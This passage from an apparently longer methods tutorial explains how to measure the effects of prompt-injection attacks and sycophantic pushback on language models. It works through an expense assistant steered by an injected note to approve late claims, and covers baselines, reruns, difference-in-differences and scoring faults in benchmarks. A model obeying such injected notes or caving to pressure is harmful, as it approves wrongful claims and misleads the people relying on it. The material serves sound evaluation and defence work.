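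A paraphrase can reveal instability that an identical rerun would miss, and unlike a placebo it adds no new material to the file. In their main method, Yang and colleagues have a language model reword the text, changing nearly the same fraction of tokens as the edit they are testing. They used this baseline to re-examine an earlier study that had reported that gender and writing style influence models' treatment decisions. Only 5 of their 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The method can still find real effects, since it detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

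A flip rate ignores direction, so two edits can have the same rate even if one changes answers in different directions and the other changes them all in the same direction. Yang and colleagues detect a consistent direction using a regression with a signed effect. With an attack, the tester knows which direction matters and can compare how often answers flip to the one the attack promotes under the attack and under a paraphrase. Flip rates also miss shifts too small to change the answer, such as a fall from 95% to 85% in the probability of rejecting a claim. Comparing the model's probabilities directly, where they are available, is much more sensitive.

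Tests that add a hint to a question and count changes to the hinted answer need a similar correction, because some random changes will land on that answer. A second run without the hint measures directly how often this happens. With four options, a third of random changes would land on the hinted answer if they were spread evenly over the other three. An even spread is doubtful when the hint points to a tempting wrong answer, such as those in MisleadQA, which models favoured even without supporting text.

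### Items kept after one clean run

Random changes also distort measures that keep only the items a model got right. If each of 200 claims has a 30% chance of approval on each run, one clean run leaves 140 claims that the assistant did not approve. On a second run, still without the note, it will approve about 42 of those 140. The first run selected claims that the assistant happened not to approve that time, which doesn't show that its answers on them are reliable.

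In the running example, 42 of the 140 clean non-lures (30%) became approvals with the note. If the note works on firm claims, 12 of those 140 would have become approvals in a second clean run, and if it works on borderline claims, 24 would have. So 9 or 17 of the 30 percentage points are not due to the note.

*AdvSim2Real* publishes counts from which we can calculate how often its untrained agent's results changed without an attack. When the agent completed a task in one clean run, it failed the same task in another clean run 9.8% of the time. Under attack, it failed 39.8% to 46.0% of the tasks it had completed in the paired clean run, depending on the attacker. Between a fifth and a quarter of those failures would be expected without an attack.

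The tester can fix this by selecting items with one set of clean runs and estimating the clean lure rate with another. For example, the tester could run each claim ten times without the note, keep the claims that the assistant handled correctly in the first five runs, and use the last five to estimate how often it approves them. The tester would then subtract that rate from the attacked rate on the same claims. Using the same five runs for both would always give a clean lure rate of zero, because any claim the assistant approved in those runs would already have been dropped.

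Requiring correct answers on more runs also removes more lucky answers. A claim that the assistant approves half the time has a one-in-two chance of passing one clean run, but only a one-in-32 chance of passing five. This may partly explain why MisleadQA's lure rate fell when the experimenters required three correct answers per question instead of one, though the remaining questions were probably easier too.

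### Borderline items

A drawback of strict selection is that the borderline items it removes may be the ones most open to influence. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this on eleven commercial models with about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each conversation contains a question, an answer that usually came from the model itself, one line of pushback from the user, and a request to answer again. In the matched control, they delete only the line of pushback. The effect of the line is the rate of changed answers with it minus the rate without it.

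The control is needed because some models often change their answers even when the user doesn't push back. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time. Without the control, the flip rate would have counted those changes as giving in to the user.

Huang and Zhang asked each model 21 times whether the narrator had done wrong in each of 240 short stories, to find the borderline ones. They then had the user state the opposite view fairly confidently. Averaged over ten models, the effect was 39.7 points larger on borderline stories, where at least four of the 21 answers had differed from the majority, than on stories where all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the borderline stories, of which there were only ten, and 17.5 points on the unanimous ones.

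Unanimous stories were far more common, making up 175 to 223 of the 240 for each model. They accounted for about half of the total effect on the three models that the user's opinion moved most, and a tester who assumed that the opinion moves only models whose answers already vary would miss that half. A tester who kept only the unanimous stories would report an effect of 17.5 points for Sonnet 5 instead of the 25.5 points it showed on all 240.

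When the replayed answer was one the model rarely gave, the same fairly confident line raised the rate of changed answers by 32.5 to 76.8 points over the control in nine of ten models, and the wording of the line hardly mattered. Huang and Zhang attribute most of this to the model returning to its usual answer, not to deference. An expense tester who selects claims with a surprising clean answer will see the same kind of return and could easily mistake it for an effect of the note.

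A model that gives the same answer in 21 runs could still have up to a 13% chance of giving the other answer on each run, at 95% confidence. After five identical answers, that chance could be as high as 45%, so "correct in all five clean runs" is a useful filter but weak evidence about any single claim.

### How many runs

More runs per claim reduce the noise from sampling, but they do nothing about the fact that the note affects some claims more than others. With n independent claims and K runs per claim in each condition, the standard error of the net effect is

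√[(V + (W₀ + W₁)/K)/n]

V is the variance of the note's true effect across claims. W₀ and W₁ are the averages of p(1 − p) without and with the note. Each is half the share of claims whose verdict on the lure changes between two runs of that condition. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for 200 claims under the three explanations above.

| Explanation | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
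|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are fixed | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The note works on firm claims | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| The note works on borderline claims | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Five runs per condition on 200 claims take 2,000 runs. The tester could instead use those runs to test 1,000 claims once in each condition, and the standard error would be 1.6 points under all three explanations. Adding claims is therefore better than repeating runs if new claims are easy to write and check. The tester still needs repeated runs to select claims or to find out how much of the gross flip rate is due to chance.

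Bounite and Iklassov give a similar formula for the noise in a single ASR when the cases stay the same. If a share I of the verdicts on n cases differs between two runs, the standard deviation of an average over K runs is √(I/(2nK)). For Llama-3.1-8B, 13.6% of 400 verdicts differed between two keys, so the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points for one run and 0.5 for an average of eight.

In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested whether renaming the tools in a benchmark changes its ASR. They measured this kind of noise by comparing two sets of renamed cases that were byte-for-byte identical. On GPT-5-mini, with 203 cases run three times each, one of the two appeared to lower the ASR by 1.0 point and the other by 3.1. A mildly threatening tool name lowered it by 3.0 points, slightly less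 than the second identical set did by chance.

Like the earlier interval for the net effect, these formulas assume independent claims. Repeated runs of one claim aren't independent, nor are claims written from one template, so they need to be grouped when computing the interval. In another of their tests, Karamchandani and colleagues gave 36 malicious tools more neutral names and ran each tool on five tasks, three times per task. To get an interval, they drew 36 tools at random with replacement, kept all the runs for each tool drawn, recalculated the effect, and repeated this 10,000 times. On GPT-5-mini, the new names raised the ASR by 11.7 points, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 19.1. Treating all the runs as independent would have given a narrower interval, about 6 to 18.

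Clustering sometimes changes the conclusion. Bounite and Iklassov tested Mistral-Nemo-12B with its tool list sorted and then reversed. 33 attacks succeeded only with the sorted list and 7 only with the reversed one, and McNemar's test gave an adjusted p of 0.0002. But the 400 cases come from ten scenarios, such as a medical advisor or a financial analyst, and a test that treated each scenario as one unit gave an adjusted p of 0.41.

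With only a few runs, the usual interval can also be far too narrow. If the assistant never approves a claim in five runs, the textbook formula gives a rate of 0% plus or minus 0. Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, instead assume at first that every success rate is equally likely, then update that assumption with the results. For this claim, their method gives an estimate of 14% and a 95% probability that the true rate is below 39%. They also group prompts with similar meanings and assume one rate per group, so 20 similar claims with no approvals in 100 runs would give an estimate of 1%. Grouping is risky for expense claims, because two almost identical files can fall on opposite sides of the deadline.

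For the expense assistant, a sensible pilot is two clean runs of all 200 claims. If almost no verdicts change, one run per condition is enough, and the company should use the rest of its budget for new claims. If 24 change, five runs per condition might lower the standard error from 3.5 to 2.8 points. If 48 change, five runs might lower it to 2.0. These figures may be off because V and W₁ depend on what the note does, so the tester should recalculate them after the first few attacked runs of each claim.

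## Using difference-in-differences

Subtracting the clean rate shows how many wrongful approvals the note adds, but not whether it adds more under a vague rule than under a clear one, or more on one model than on another. To compare two such effects, a tester can use difference-in-differences, which is the change an attack produces in one group or outcome minus the change in a comparison group or outcome.

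### The method in economics

Economists use difference-in-differences mostly where they can't run an experiment. In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the rise. Average staff per restaurant, in full-time equivalents, went from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. The estimated effect of the rise is 0.59 − (−2.16), or 2.75 jobs per restaurant. In general,

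DiD = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Pennsylvania's change is used to estimate the change New Jersey would have had without the minimum wage rise. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) describes the assumption this requires, which economists call parallel trends. It assumes that without the treatment, the average outcome in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups may start at different levels.

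A regression with an interaction term gives the same estimate:

Y = α + θ·Group + ζ·After + β·(Group × After) + error

Group is 1 for the treated group and After is 1 for the later period, so their product is 1 only for the treated group after treatment. The coefficient on this product, β, is the difference-in-differences. For an attack, After is 1 when the file contains the note, and Group can indicate which model, defence or wording of the rule is used.

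### When one difference is enough

A tester can observe the expense assistant without the note, whereas Card and Krueger could not observe New Jersey in late 1992 without the higher wage. If the tester runs every claim with and without the note and nothing else differs, the single difference of 45 − 30 = 15 points estimates the note's total effect. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, note that a single difference also suffices when treatment is random. A second subtraction would answer a narrower question, such as how much of the effect is specific to the lure, but would not make the 15 more accurate.

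Estimating the total effect requires a second difference only if something besides the note changed between the clean and attacked runs. Suppose the tester did the clean runs in March and the attacked runs in June, and the provider updated the model in between. Approvals rise from 30% to 50%. On another set of late claims, run without the note both times, they rise from 28% to 33%. The estimated effect is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points, provided that the update alone would have changed the approval rate equally in both sets. Repeating the clean runs in June would remove the need for that assumption.

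### Lures against other errors

The table turns the running example's counts into rates.

| Answer | Clean | With note | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure | 30% | 45% | +15 |
| Other error | 10% | 13% | +3 |
| Correct | 60% | 42% | −18 |

If the note only confused the assistant, one might expect lures and other errors to rise together. Subtracting the rise in other errors from the rise in lures gives (45 − 30) − (13 − 10) = 12 points of steering beyond general disruption. The standard error, calculated from the changes in each claim's answer, is 5.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 22. The other 3 points of the 15-point rise in lures are still wrongful approvals that the note caused, and a filter that removed the note would prevent all 15.

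The 12-point estimate assumes that disruption adds as many percentage points to lures as to other errors. But lures are three times as common in the clean runs. If disruption instead raised both kinds of error by the same proportion, lures would rise from 30% to 39% as other errors rose from 10% to 13%, and steering would account for only 6 points.

The answers also share a fixed total, so each extra approval replaces another answer. Suppose a different note turned 15 of the 20 other errors into approvals and did nothing else. Approvals would rise by 7.5 points and other errors would fall by 7.5. The difference-in-differences would be 15 points, twice the true increase in approvals.

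The same problem affects the 12-point estimate, though less severely. In the earlier control test, the placebo note, which named no option, raised approvals from 30% to 36% and escalations from 5% to 12%. Assuming rejections for the wrong reason stayed the same, other errors rose from 10% to 17%. Compared with the placebo, the attack produced 9 points more approvals and 4 points fewer other errors, and the difference-in-differences counts both as steering. The 9-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of naming *approve* on approvals. Testers with placebo runs should use it, and compare with other errors only when they have no placebo condition.

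Subtraction can also remove too much if the treatment affects the comparison outcome. For example, auditors often look for benchmark leaks by checking whether a model does better on a question's published wording than on a paraphrase. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the published wording of a hundred questions. Compared with questions they had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. An audit that subtracts the second gain from the first finds an advantage of only about 6 points. By their estimate, it misses 76% of the leak's effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%.

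### Comparing models and defences

Difference-in-differences can also compare two models or two defences, each against its own clean rate. Suppose the company adds a protective instruction to the expense assistant's prompt and runs the same claims again, with these invented results.

| | Clean | With note | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Defence | 20% | 28% | 8 points |

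The defence lowers the error rate under attack by 17 points, but it also lowers the rate by 10 points when nobody is attacking. The attack's effect therefore falls from 15 points to 8, and this 7-point reduction is the difference-in-differences. The company benefits from all 17 points, but it should not advertise all of them as protection against injected text.

The seven-point difference is also uncertain. If each net effect has a standard error of 3.5 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 17. Since the same 200 claims ran in all four conditions, the tester can estimate this uncertainty better by calculating the difference-in-differences for each claim and taking the standard error of the mean. In a regression, this means clustering the standard errors by claim, or by template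 if several claims share one.

An interaction can be the main finding. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) tested injected text on models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. Its analysis of 2022 search data covered three models and eleven languages, and the outcome was already a difference between labels. The effect of language varied significantly between models. This interaction accounted for about ten times as much variation as the model and language effects combined, so an average ranking of languages would be of little use for understanding any particular judge. But it accounted for only 1.6% of all the variation, and with nearly 175,000 observations, even a small interaction can be highly significant.

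Defences can interact too. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) switched layers of defence on and off in a system that retrieves building regulations. The retrieval layer's effect ranged from +0.097 to +0.435 depending on which other layers were on, so the layers' separate effects can't simply be added together. The generation layer cut accuracy on clean items by 74 percentage points on its own and by 60 with the retrieval layer on.

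A model with very low accuracy can look immune to an attack because its accuracy has little room to fall. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested agents that answer questions by searching an invented web, and placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, a loss of 46.9 points. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, had accuracies of only 0.3% and 0.0% to begin with, so they could lose almost nothing. The difference between their losses and GPT-5's therefore does not show that they are better at spotting a false source.

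### A vague rule and a clear one

Rewriting the expense rule as "within 30 days of purchase" cut the clean lure rate from 30% to 5%. Suppose the tester also runs the note under the new wording, and the assistant approves 17% of the claims.

| Rule | Clean | With note | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Clear | 5% | 17% | 12 points |

The 45% splits into four parts, which are also the four coefficients of the regression:

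- 5 points are residual error, which occurs with a clear rule and no note (α).
- 25 points come from ambiguity, the extra approvals under the vague rule without the note (θ).
- 12 points come from the attack, the extra approvals that the note causes under the clear rule (ζ).
- 3 points are interaction, the further increase when the rule is vague and the note is present (β).

These are parts of a rate, so the tester can't assign each of the 90 approvals to one of the four parts. The 3 points depend on both causes, so whichever repair comes first removes them. If the company first installs a perfect filter, the approval rate falls by 15 points, and rewriting the rule then lowers it by another 25. If it rewrites the rule first, the rate falls by 28 points, and the filter then lowers it by another 12. If the company can afford only one repair, it should rewrite the rule, because that lowers the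 rate more.

The evidence for any interaction is weak. Suppose 26 claims moved to approval under the clear rule and two moved away. The net effect then has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the interaction's is about 4.3 points if the two estimates are independent. The 95% interval for the interaction is roughly −5 to 11 points. The tester would need about 1,600 claims for the interval around an observed interaction of 3 points to exclude zero.

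### The answer depends on the scale

Even with unlimited claims, these rates would not show whether ambiguity makes the assistant easier to capture, because the answer depends on how the tester measures the change. Instead of percentage points, the tester could use the odds, p/(1 − p). A rate of 30% has odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Statisticians often compare the natural logarithms of the odds, as logistic regression does.

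The last column shows the attacked rate under the vague rule that would count as "no interaction" on each scale.

| Scale | Effect, vague rule | Effect, clear rule | Rate if effects were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 12 | 42% |
| Abbott's correction | 21.4% | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.65 | 1.36 | 62.5% |
| Attacked rate ÷ clean rate | 1.5 | 3.4 | 102% |

The observed 45% is above the first two benchmarks and below the others. An ordinary regression would therefore give a positive interaction of 3 points, while a logistic regression on the same runs would give a negative interaction of 0.71. The ratio scale is unsuitable here because it implies a rate of 102%, which is impossible, but the other three scales are all reasonable.

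The choice of scale should depend on the tester's question. A company that pays for every wrongful approval cares about percentage points, and the note adds more of those under the vague rule. Abbott's correction suits a tester who wants to know how often the note causes a wrongful approval among claims the model would not have approved without it, at least if the note never prevents an approval. Log-odds suit a tester who assumes that the note shifts the model's leaning toward approval by a fixed amount in each decision. A shift that raises a rate from 5% to 17% would raise a rate of 50% to about 80%, so the same shift adds 12 points in the first case and 30 in the second.

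Comparing changes in log-odds can mislead when some claims are more likely to be approved than others. Suppose that under the vague rule the assistant always approves a quarter of the claims, with or without the note, because it counts from the return date. Among the other three-quarters, the note raises the approval rate from 6.7% to 26.7%. That is a change of 1.63 in log-odds, compared with 1.36 under the clear rule, so the order reverses again and the effect is larger under the vague rule. Running the assistant repeatedly on the same claims without the note would show whether such a group exists.

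The tester can conclude from these rates that the vague rule produces more wrongful approvals under attack, and that the note added slightly more of them under the vague rule than under the other wording in this sample. The claim that ambiguity makes the model easier to capture needs a stated scale, because the scales disagree here on the direction of the difference. They would agree if both wordings had the same clean rate, or if the note raised approvals under only one wording.

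Keeping only the claims that the assistant did not approve in one clean run would make both clean rates 0%, but it would bring back the problem of selecting on a single run. If every claim had a 30% chance of approval under the vague rule and a 5% chance under the clear one, a second clean run would produce a difference-in-differences of 25 points without any attack. Roth and colleagues warn of the same problem in economics, where matching groups on earlier outcomes can select units that had an unusual year.

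These reversals are consistent with a result by Roth and Sant'Anna. They prove that, for outcomes with only two values, if parallel trends holds with the values coded as 0 and 1, it holds with any other two numbers. Their result covers recoding each claim's outcome, for example scoring an approval as 100 instead of 1. It doesn't cover log-odds, which transform the whole group's rate.

### Testing for parallel trends

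If the tester runs every claim under both wordings, with and without the note, the 3-point interaction is a measured difference and requires no assumption about trends. The tester needs such an assumption when using one change to predict another. When comparing lures with other errors, the tester assumes that disruption alone would have raised both by the same number of points. For two models or two wordings, the assumption is that the note would add the same number of points to each if they were equally easy to capture.

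This can't hold near the ends of the scale. If the note adds 15 points to one model's lure rate, a second model with a clean lure rate of 90% will look at least 5 points more resistant, even if it obeys the note every time. Near 0%, a defence has little room to lower the clean rate, and an attack that makes the model more accurate would not show up in the lure rate. The tester should report the clean and attacked rates beside any interaction, and should not use this measure to rank models whose clean rates are close to either end.

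Economists often check a difference-in-differences design by testing whether the groups moved together before the treatment. The closest equivalent here is to replace the attack with a neutral or placebo note and calculate the same difference-in-differences. In the comparison of lures with other errors, the earlier placebo gives 6 − 7 = −1 point, which is consistent with equal disruption. In the comparison of two wordings, a clear gap under the placebo would mean that the vague rule makes the assistant more sensitive to added text in general, so the tester could not attribute the whole interaction to the request for approval.

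Comparing two clean runs, with one labelled as the attack, can reveal a scoring mistake or a change in the model between runs, but not how the groups react to added text. Opoku and Banahene use a stricter check of their code. They treat each version of a question as the original in turn, and the average over all the versions is exactly zero by algebra. They point out that passing this check doesn't show that a real original and its rewrites are equally difficult.

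Even if the groups pass a test for parallel trends before treatment, their trends can diverge later for reasons unrelated to it. Roth and colleagues repeat an example in which boys and girls grow at the same rate until about 13 and then diverge, which is no evidence that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. They also show that these tests can miss real violations. In a simple case with a steady difference in trends and equally noisy estimates, a violation that the test detects half the time also produces a false treatment effect half the time, instead of the usual 5%.

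It is more informative to ask how large a violation would overturn the conclusion. CleanScore does this by measuring the gap between original and rewritten questions on a private set that no model has seen, then allowing the gap on the public benchmark to differ from it by up to a radius ρ. The expense tester could likewise assume that disruption favours lures over other errors by up to ρ points. The steering estimate then becomes 12 ± ρ, and the interval of 2 to 22 widens by ρ at each end. If ρ exceeds 2, the interval includes zero.

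### An experiment on biased messages

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used a design close to the clean, placebo and attack conditions, although they studied users, not attackers. They asked whether a user's biased message makes a model's next decision more biased. Each model made the decision with no earlier message, after a neutral message and after a biased one. They tested eight models on nine biases, including the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take). Each of the 24,300 prompts paired a bias measured in the model with a bias in the user's message.

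The table shows the differences in average bias, ignoring its direction, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias). With no message, the averages ranged from 0.342 to 0.437.

| Model | Neutral minus none | Biased minus neutral | Biased minus none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.086 | −0.035 | +0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.061 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.058 | −0.028 | +0.030 |
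| Phi-4 | +0.052 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | +0.046 | −0.007 | +0.040 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.025 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
| GPT-4o | +0.019 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.101 | +0.037 | −0.064 |

A study without the neutral condition would have found that biased messages make six of the eight models more biased. In five of those six, the biased message produced less bias than a neutral one, though the difference for Qwen is not statistically significant, so the increase came from having any message at all. GPT-4o would have looked unaffected because two opposite effects of about 0.02 cancelled out.

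Weerasekara and colleagues then applied difference-in-differences, with neutral messages as the comparison group and the arrival of the message as the event. Both groups share the same answers from before the message, so those answers cancel:

(biased − none) − (neutral − none) = biased − neutral

The second subtraction therefore adds nothing to the middle column of the table. The regression does give a separate estimate of the effect for each bias. Most of the estimates are negative, but those for the planning fallacy are positive, with intervals that exclude zero in most models.

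Their regression also clusters the standard errors by scenario, which matters because they reused one neutral message per scenario across all nine biased messages. Each "neutral minus none" value therefore appears nine times in the data. If the ordinary t-test for that column used every row, its standard error is too small by a factor of three. For Llama-3.1-8B, correcting the reported t of 13.3 would give about 4.4, which is still well beyond chance, but a weaker result might no longer be significant.

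They also tried two methods designed mainly for observational data. One of them, propensity score matching, pairs treated and untreated cases that looked equally likely to receive the treatment. They used it to compare messages showing the bias under test with messages showing a different bias, matched on length, sentiment, assertiveness and emotional intensity. The difference was near zero for all eight models, and they conclude that message style does not explain their results. But this comparison contains no neutral messages, so it can't show whether style explains the gap between neutral and biased ones. Writing neutral messages of the same length and tone would test that directly.

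Synthetic control builds a comparison from a weighted mix of untreated units, such as several states that together resemble New Jersey. Here the treated unit is a bias paired with a message showing the same bias, and the eight other messages supply the mix. To judge a gap, Weerasekara and colleagues recalculated it with each of the eight as the treated message. They report p = 0.000 for the planning fallacy because none of the eight gaps was larger. But if the nine messages were interchangeable, the matching message would have the largest gap one time in nine, so the evidence from one model is closer to p = 0.11. They give the number of models that pass as seven in one place and eight in another. Agreement among so many models is more persuasive than any single p-value, though all of them were given the same messages.

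Neither method adds much to this experiment, because the researchers controlled which message each model received and could run the comparison they wanted. The methods are better suited to company logs, where employees decide which files contain notes and nobody can rerun the old model.

### Pushing in opposite directions

Another way to cancel the effect of added text is to compare two opposite pushes. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure sycophancy by adding a sentence such as "I'm certain" followed by a claim or its negation. They compare how often a model gives an answer A after a push towards A and after a push away from it:

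S = log₁₀[(P(A | push towards A) + τ) / (P(A | push away from A) + τ)]

The constant τ, one in a million, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the direction of the push makes no difference, and a score of 1 means A is ten times as common after the push towards it as after the push away from it. The method needs no answer key. Both sentences name A, so the effect of mentioning an answer should largely cancel out.

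However, S doesn't use a clean condition. The expense assistant approves 45% of claims with the attack and 25% with the note that asks for *escalate*. Treating these as the two pushes gives S = 0.26. The score would be the same if the clean rate were 25% and only the attack worked, or if the clean rate were 45% and only the opposite note worked. S also depends on which answer the tester picks as A. If A is "does not approve", the same runs give rates of 75% and 55%, and S falls to 0.13.

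When a rate is near zero, τ can dominate the score. Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three datasets. When asked to choose the better of two responses, Mistral Large 3 reached S = 5.97 with one strongly worded push. A score that high is possible only if the model never chose A after being pushed away from it. If it had chosen A once in 500 prompts, the score would have been about 2.7.

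In Bhalla and Gligorić's results, Mistral's average score was 0.52 when it judged who was at fault in a personal conflict and 1.35 when it chose between responses. They suggest that models are easier to influence when choosing between responses because those preferences are the most ambiguous. But the tasks also differ in their texts and answer options, and perhaps in how often the model would choose A without a push. The same increase in percentage points produces a larger ratio when an answer starts out rare. To test whether ambiguity explains the difference, they would need ambiguous and clarified versions of the same questions, each also run without a push.

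## Finding errors that subtraction does not remove

The corrections so far assume that the tester ran the intended attack and scored it properly. A scoring fault that affects attacked and clean runs equally may cancel out when the tester subtracts the clean rate, but many faults affect only the attacked runs. Adding more claims and reruns makes the result more precise but does not correct these faults.

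The table uses invented figures to show how three such faults would change the expense assistant's results. The last two rows assume that the fault affects claims at random.

| Fault | With note | Clean | Apparent net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| The scorer also counts 20 rejections that quote the note's request | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| Half of the files lack the note | 37.5% | 30% | 7.5 points |
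| A fifth of the attacked runs time out and count as failed attacks | 36% | 30% | 6 points |

The clean rate is correct in every row, so checking it again would reveal nothing.

### Scoring the wrong event

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited an earlier benchmark of attacks on agents that read email and files and query a database. The benchmark's scorer recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of how it used the tool. For example, an attacker might want a database query that exposes suppliers' bank details, but the user's own task often needed a database query too, so an agent that ignored the injected text and did that task was counted as hijacked.

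Shaw built a corrected test that saves every tool call, then scored the same 258 attacked runs in two ways. When the scorer checked only the tool name, 56 runs (21.7%) counted as successes. When it also checked the arguments, such as the address an email went to, three (1.2%) did. The runs reuse 43 attacks on two models, with and without defences, so neither figure is a good estimate for any one model, but the difference between them comes entirely from the scoring.

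In the 53 misjudged runs, the agent behaved properly but the scorer recorded the result wrongly. These are not endogenous errors, in which the model gives a wrong answer and the scorer records it correctly. Clean runs scored by tool name would probably show a similar rate, since the task needs the same query with or without the attack, and subtraction would then cancel most of the inflation. But the tester would report a clean lure rate of about 20% for an agent that had made no mistake, and might buy a better model when only the scorer needed fixing. Subtraction would also hide some real captures. If an agent under attack queries the database once for the user and again for the attacker, its clean and attacked runs both count as attack successes, and the difference is zero.

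Other scoring errors appear only under attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injected text on models that produce compliance documents. One output reported that the source contained an instruction to change a quoted price to $0.01, but used the real total of $11,040. A scorer that searched for "0.01" would count this as a successful attack. Subtraction would not remove the error, because no clean run would mention that figure.

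This possibility weakens an argument in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026). None of its clean runs on four models produced the attacker's marker word, so the paper concludes that every success under attack was real. But without the injected text, a model has no marker to quote, so clean runs can't show how the scorer treats a refusal that quotes the marker.

The easiest check is to write a few replies by hand and run the scorer on them. For the expense assistant, one reply should approve the claim, one should reject it while quoting the note, one should approve a different claim in the same file, and one should be empty. The tester can also use two scorers and read the runs where they disagree.

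*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks on command-line agents in two ways. A language-model judge read the record of each run and decided whether the injected text had influenced the agent's actions. A program checked for concrete results, such as an altered credential file. The table gives the ASR under each method for five of the 19 models.

| Model | Judge | Program |
|---|---|---|
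| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |

GPT-5.4 looks more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo according to the judge's verdicts, but much less resistant according to the program's. The judge agreed only moderately with human labels on a sample of 219 items (kappa 0.53) and tended to miss successful attacks. A panel of three models agreed with those labels much more closely (kappa 0.92).

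### Text that never arrived

The benchmark that Shaw audited also failed to deliver most of its attacks. Each scenario included a free-text description of where the injected text should go, but the software inserted the text only if the description exactly matched one of four phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no warning. Only 4 of the 43 attacks reached the test environment, but the other 39 still counted as attack trials.

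If undelivered attacks behave like clean runs, the measured net effect is the true effect multiplied by the share of attacks delivered. With 4 in 43 delivered, the expense assistant's 15-point effect would be measured as 1.4 points. Even an assistant that obeyed every note would show a net effect of only about 6.5 points, because its approval rate can rise by at most 70 points.

In the audited benchmark, runs with undelivered attacks differed from clean runs because all the scenarios shared one environment. Agents met whatever was already in it, including one crude piece of injected text, so the results repeatedly measured the effect of the same text. The benchmark had reported an ASR of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In Shaw's corrected test it was zero, although the model opened the injected content in 41 of the 43 attacks. Shaw attributes much of the fall to the delivery and scoring faults together.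 The new result doesn't show that the model is safe, since the delivered attacks were subtle and a cruder one might work. Zero successes in 43 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of several per cent.

Sometimes the attack text is in the right place but the agent has no reason to read it. In one task from *WASP*, a benchmark of attacks on web agents by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), the agent is asked to comment on a reported issue, and the attack is in the issue's description. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that the agent can post the comment without reading the description, and revises the task so that the wording of the comment depends on whether the description mentions critical data loss. The revision also gave the issues less conspicuous titles and reworded most of the attacks, so a change in ASR would not show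 the effect of delivery alone.

When an attack never reaches the model, attacked and clean answers disagree no more often than two sets of clean answers do. A note that reaches the model but has no effect would produce the same pattern, so the tester has to look at the model's input. For the expense assistant, that means searching the text the model received for a distinctive phrase from the note. Checking that the file was attached isn't enough, because the software may have cut off a long file or failed to read a scanned page.

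Shaw's program makes several checks before it runs anything. It stops if:

- it can't find the place where the injected text should go
- the user's task never requires the agent to read that place
- the attacker's goal needs a tool or a database column that doesn't exist
- the user's task is impossible with the files and tools provided

An agent that never opens the file has avoided the attack, which is different from a software fault that leaves the note out of the file. The tester can report the effect over all runs and also over only those in which the agent opened the file, as long as the clean runs are restricted in the same way. The second comparison is fair if the note is visible only inside the file, because the note can't then have influenced the agent's decision to open it.

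### Attacks that are not attacks

A test can deliver and score its items correctly even when the items themselves are wrong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied how confident detectors are when they miss an attack. Detectors are separate models that read incoming text and estimate the probability that it contains an attack. Biswas measured "severity", the average of one minus the estimated probability over the missed attacks, and discarded three attempts before reaching the final result.

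The first attempt gave the detectors injected instructions on their own, although in practice such instructions arrive inside a document. The second attempt used a detector that Biswas had trained on standalone prompts. This detector flagged almost every document, harmless or not, so it was reacting to an unfamiliar kind of text. In the third attempt, many of the "attacks" were ordinary requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, and a detector is arguably right to let those through.

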